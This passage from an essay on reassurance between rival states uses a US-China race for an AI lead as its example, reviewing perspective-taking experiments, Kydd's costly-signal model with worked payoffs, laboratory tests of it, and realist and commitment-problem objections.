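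In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone on video was lying. The researchers told some of them to imagine themselves in the other person's position and gave others no special instructions. The perspective takers reported trying harder to see the other person's view, but they were slightly less accurate overall (*d* = −0.26, 95% confidence interval −0.40 to −0.12). This loss of accuracy was not consistent across experiments, and in one, perspective taking helped. Later experiments with friends and couples, who knew much more about each other, found no consistent benefit either. Perspective taking sometimes made people more confident.

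Eyal and colleagues also doubt some earlier evidence that perspective-taking improves accuracy. Only one experiment by Gilin's team measured accuracy, and the partners in it were hypothetical, so participants were counted as right if they agreed with the researchers' opinion of those partners.

Their broader criticism applies directly to the assumption of obvious benevolence. Perspective taking does make people rely less on their own point of view. If a researcher picks a topic on which two groups are known to disagree, anything that stops people projecting their own opinion will improve their guesses, even if they have learned nothing about the other group. In the invented survey described earlier, Americans guessed that 65 percent of Chinese would call American patrols defensive, when only 20 percent did. An exercise that merely made the Americans less confident would usefully bring their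 guesses closer to 20. But it would also lower the guesses of Americans who had started at 20, and make them see more fear or hostility than there was.

Perspective-taking may not reduce people's tendency to assume that others can see their intentions. Eyal and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Vorauer and Sucharyna, in which encouraging people to take a close partner's perspective made them overestimate even more how well the partner could read their values, preferences and feelings. Perhaps people who imagine someone looking at them end up thinking about themselves. If leaders respond in the same way, a president who tries to see America through Chinese eyes could become more confident that its good intentions are visible.

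Landau-Wells tested the more specific skill of understanding why other people feel threatened. Half of her 839 American participants rated how much they worried about each of nine possible harms from climate change or illegal immigration, such as physical injury or lost money. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. A guess counted as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had given. The odds of an accurate guess were two to three times higher for participants who shared the worry, and sharing a party or ideology did not explain the difference.

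People who did not share the worry guessed no better than chance. Their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random wrong guesses, so they had tried, but with a mistaken picture of the worried people. Asking participants to consider the worried people's emotions first did not significantly help. An official who sees nothing alarming in his own country's lead is in the same position as the unworried participants, with the added difficulty that his rival may be hiding what it thinks.

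### Asking, and the four ways of seeing

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues found that getting another person's view directly in conversation made people more accurate, while trying to imagine it did not. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* explains that imagination is limited because it combines what people already believe about others with their own reactions. If those beliefs are wrong, more effort will not correct them.

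Rivals can't always learn what they need by asking each other directly, because the one who answers may lie. Reagan got around this problem partly by asking Yugoslavia's president, who knew Soviet leaders but did not speak for them. Defectors, neutral diplomats and private Party documents might serve the same purpose.

Some evidence also suggests that experienced officials can do better than the participants in these studies. Baker (2019) interviewed former American officials and argues in *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation* that the empathy some of them developed helped to reduce tension with Iran. But officials may overrate their own insight when they describe a success. They may also have learned about Iranian fears from Iranians rather than by imagining the Iranian point of view.

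Abbe also favours asking over imagining. She thinks perspective taking is necessary but can backfire between competitors, so she wants officials to practise what she calls perspective seeking, which means looking for evidence that would test their assumptions. Among the techniques she recommends is one called the *four ways of seeing*, used in Army training on red teaming, where a group challenges its own side's plans by thinking as an opponent would. The group writes down how each side sees itself and how each sees the other. An American team considering a lead in AI might fill in the four boxes like this:

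| | The United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As Americans see it | A careful country that needs a lead to make AI safe | A surveillance state that would use AI to dominate others |
| As Chinese leaders see it | A hegemon that restricts chips to hold China down | A developing country that is catching up and threatens nobody |

The lower left box is the useful one here because an analyst who assumes that American benevolence is obvious would have to write "a country that means us no harm" in it, and a colleague could ask how he knows. Nobody had to write that sentence down in the 1984 estimates. The exercise's weakness is that Americans fill in all four boxes. Unless they look up what Chinese leaders have said and done, filling in the bottom row is just more perspective taking.

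Abbe's 2026 monograph makes five recommendations. She wants the United States to teach officials about other cultures and their own, as the Army did during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and to recruit people who grew up in two cultures or who don't need a quick, definite answer. She would build checks into ordinary planning, such as the four ways of seeing and the premortem, in which planners imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. She also asks leaders to slow decisions down, since fatigue, time pressure and threat make people rely on instinct. She wants more support for language training and for study or service abroad, because few Americans speak a Chinese language and travel between the United States and China has fallen since 2020.

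These proposals are sensible and mostly cheap, though the research behind them is about habits of thought, not whether such programmes improve policy. Most would improve leaders' advisers, but in 1945 Truman already had advisers who understood how the bomb looked from Moscow, and they told him so in writing.

### How a costly signal works

If the leading state understands that its rival is afraid, it can say that it means no harm, but a state planning an attack would say the same. The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed that a harmless state should do something a hostile one would be unwilling to do, such as cutting its offensive forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, or joining an institution that limits what it can do.

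Kydd's model has two rounds, and the stakes can differ between them. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows whether it is benign or hostile but not what the other is. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with these payoffs for the second round:

| What happens | A benign player gets | A hostile player gets |
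| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player defects and the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The player cooperates and the partner defects | $0 | $0 |

Both types lose equally if a partner exploits them, but only the hostile type would rather exploit a partner than cooperate. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight, so it matters a fifth as much as the second when the weight is 0.2 and equally when it is 1.

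Suppose a player sees a 1/3 chance that its partner is benign. Suppose also that everyone expects benign players to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones to defect, and that benign players then trust only a partner who cooperated. If the two rounds matter equally:

- a benign player who cooperates first expects 1/3 × (1.00 + 1.00) + 2/3 × (0 + 0.33) = $0.89
- a benign player who defects first expects 1/3 × (0.67 + 0.33) + 2/3 × (0.33 + 0.33) = $0.78
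- a hostile player who pretends to be benign expects 1/3 × (0.67 + 1.00) + 2/3 × (0 + 0.33) = $0.78
- a hostile player who defects first expects 1/3 × (1.00 + 0.33) + 2/3 × (0.33 + 0.33) = $0.89

(The totals use exact thirds.) The benign player does better by cooperating and the hostile player does better by defecting, so each player's choice reveals which type it is. The same calculation with different stakes shows why the first step can be too small or too large.

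| Importance of the first round | Benign: cooperate / defect | Hostile: pretend / defect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | $0.62 / $0.42 | $0.60 / $0.44 | Both types cooperate, so cooperation proves nothing |
| 1 | $0.89 / $0.78 | $0.78 / $0.89 | Only benign players cooperate |
| 3 | $1.56 / $1.67 | $1.22 / $2.00 | Nobody risks cooperating |

At this level of trust, the signal works when the first round matters between about 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. If the chance that the partner is benign falls to 1/10, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd claims that the range never disappears, so two harmless states can always find a first step that is risky enough to be convincing and safe enough to take, however deeply they distrust each other.

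A state also has to want to send the signal. A government that believes its rival already knows it means no harm has no reason to make sacrifices to prove it, so a leader who makes the four-step mistake is unlikely to try Kydd's remedy.

### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran this game in 18 sessions with 321 participants at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. The computer paired them at random, assigned each one a benign or hostile type, and showed them the chance that their partner was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

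The results supported much of the model. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest, so a riskier cooperative move was better evidence that a player was benign. Players noticed this and gave more credit to the riskier moves. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

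Benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had chosen payoffs and levels of trust that favoured cooperation, so the model predicted that every benign pair would end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations. Averaged over the levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 percent. Even with the highest trust and well-chosen stakes, it reached only 54 percent. With the lowest trust, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at stakes in the middle range, which contradicts Kydd's view that harmless states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first.

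Many players were too pessimistic. Benign players defected 43 percent of the time in situations where cooperating first would have earned them more on average. In one such situation, cooperating was worth an average of 91 cents and defecting 65. Those who defected also learned less when their partner cooperated. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among players who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent. Dislike of risk may explain some of the defections, but it would not explain the less accurate guesses.

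Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that professional diplomats might play better than economics students. But the students' task was easier than any government's in one respect, because the computer gave them the exact probability that a partner was benign. They therefore could not wrongly assume that others trusted them. A state that makes that mistake might choose the wrong gesture or take a cautious reply as an insult.

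In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) asked staff at American foreign policy think tanks and members of the public about a hypothetical undemocratic rising power. Its behaviour in foreign aid and investment generally reassured them more than its statements did, but friendly statements helped further when the behaviour matched. Speeches like Truman's might therefore help if a government has already acted in line with them. The study concerned a rising state reassuring a stronger one. A state that is already far ahead would probably find it harder to reassure its rival, because the rival has more to lose if it misjudges that state's intentions.

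### The realist reply

*Offensive realists*, a school of international relations theorists that includes John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, think reassurance of this kind almost never works. As Yoder and Haynes describe the argument, states can hardly ever be confident of one another's intentions and, with no world government to protect them, have to assume the worst. A hostile state will copy any gesture that requires little sacrifice and wait for a better moment to attack, while a frightened state won't dare to make a gesture that requires a large one. Realists add that intentions can change, so even a correct judgement today is a poor guide to what a state will want in ten years.

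On this view, a leader is always wrong to think his rival knows he means no harm, because no rival could know that. An American realist should therefore be especially reluctant to treat Chinese weapons as proof of malice, since he would expect China to arm whatever its intentions.

Kydd argues that a state can always find a gesture risky enough to be convincing but not too risky to make. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state can't ignore evidence merely because it is incomplete. They conclude from their experiment that some people assume the worst, but that the international system doesn't force everyone to do so.

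Much of the dispute is about how confident a state needs to be, which depends on what it would lose if it were wrong. In the game set out at the beginning, a defensive state got 0 if it held back while the other side armed, and it would hold back only if it saw at least a 2/3 chance that the other side would too. Suppose that being caught unarmed meant destruction, worth −97 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* − 97(1 − *p*), arming is still worth 2 + *p*, and the state will hold back only if *p* is at least 0.99. No experiment has produced trust close to that level. Realists exaggerate when they apply worst-case reasoning to every rivalry, but that reasoning is hard to fault when one mistake would destroy the state.

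### Promises that successors have to keep

A costly signal can at best show what a government wants now. In Kydd's model, a player who is benign in the first round is still benign in the second, but real governments lose elections, and leaders die or change their minds. This creates a commitment problem, because a rival may believe that today's leaders are benign and still refuse to depend on their successors. Gorbachev therefore had reason to refuse Reagan's offer to share missile defences even if he trusted Reagan.

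Powers and Strange trace the standard version of the argument to the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its rival later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has pulled ahead. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. This can happen even if neither side misreads the other. More honesty would not help, because the leader can be sincere when making the promise.

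The longer a promise has to last, the less likely it is to be kept. Suppose each new administration in the stronger country has a 95 percent chance of respecting its weaker rival, regardless of what earlier ones did. The chance that ten in a row will do so is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, and for twenty it is 36 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, the figures are 90 and 82 percent. Unless the risk eventually falls to zero, a promise that has to last forever will almost certainly be broken.

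States routinely live with this uncertainty because a weaker state can usually rearm or find allies if a rival's new government turns hostile. It needs to notice in time when a president becomes dangerous, but it doesn't need to trust every future one. If the rival's lead were permanent, rearming or finding allies would no longer work. The weaker state would have to decide once, based on the rival's present leaders, whether to put itself at the mercy of all the later ones.

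A permanent lead would also make reassurance much harder. In the game above, with trust at 1/3, a hostile player will fake a friendly first move unless the first round matters at least two thirds as much as the second. If the second round decides who dominates the world for good, a hostile state would sign a trade agreement or publish its safety tests to reach that round. To be convincing, a harmless state would have to risk something comparable with the prize, such as a large part of its lead. Several smaller steps might build trust gradually, but the last one before the lead became irreversible would still have to be very large. A promise to share the benefits after winning, which some of the proposed AI deals contain, requires no sacrifice until the rival can no longer enforce it.

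The stronger state could instead make its rival less dependent on its goodwill. It might accept limits that both sides can check, or stop short of leaving the rival with no means of defending itself. Many Americans would object that the United States would then have to rely on the restraint of future Chinese governments. Their worry is justified, and a Chinese official would refuse to rely on American restraint for the same reason.
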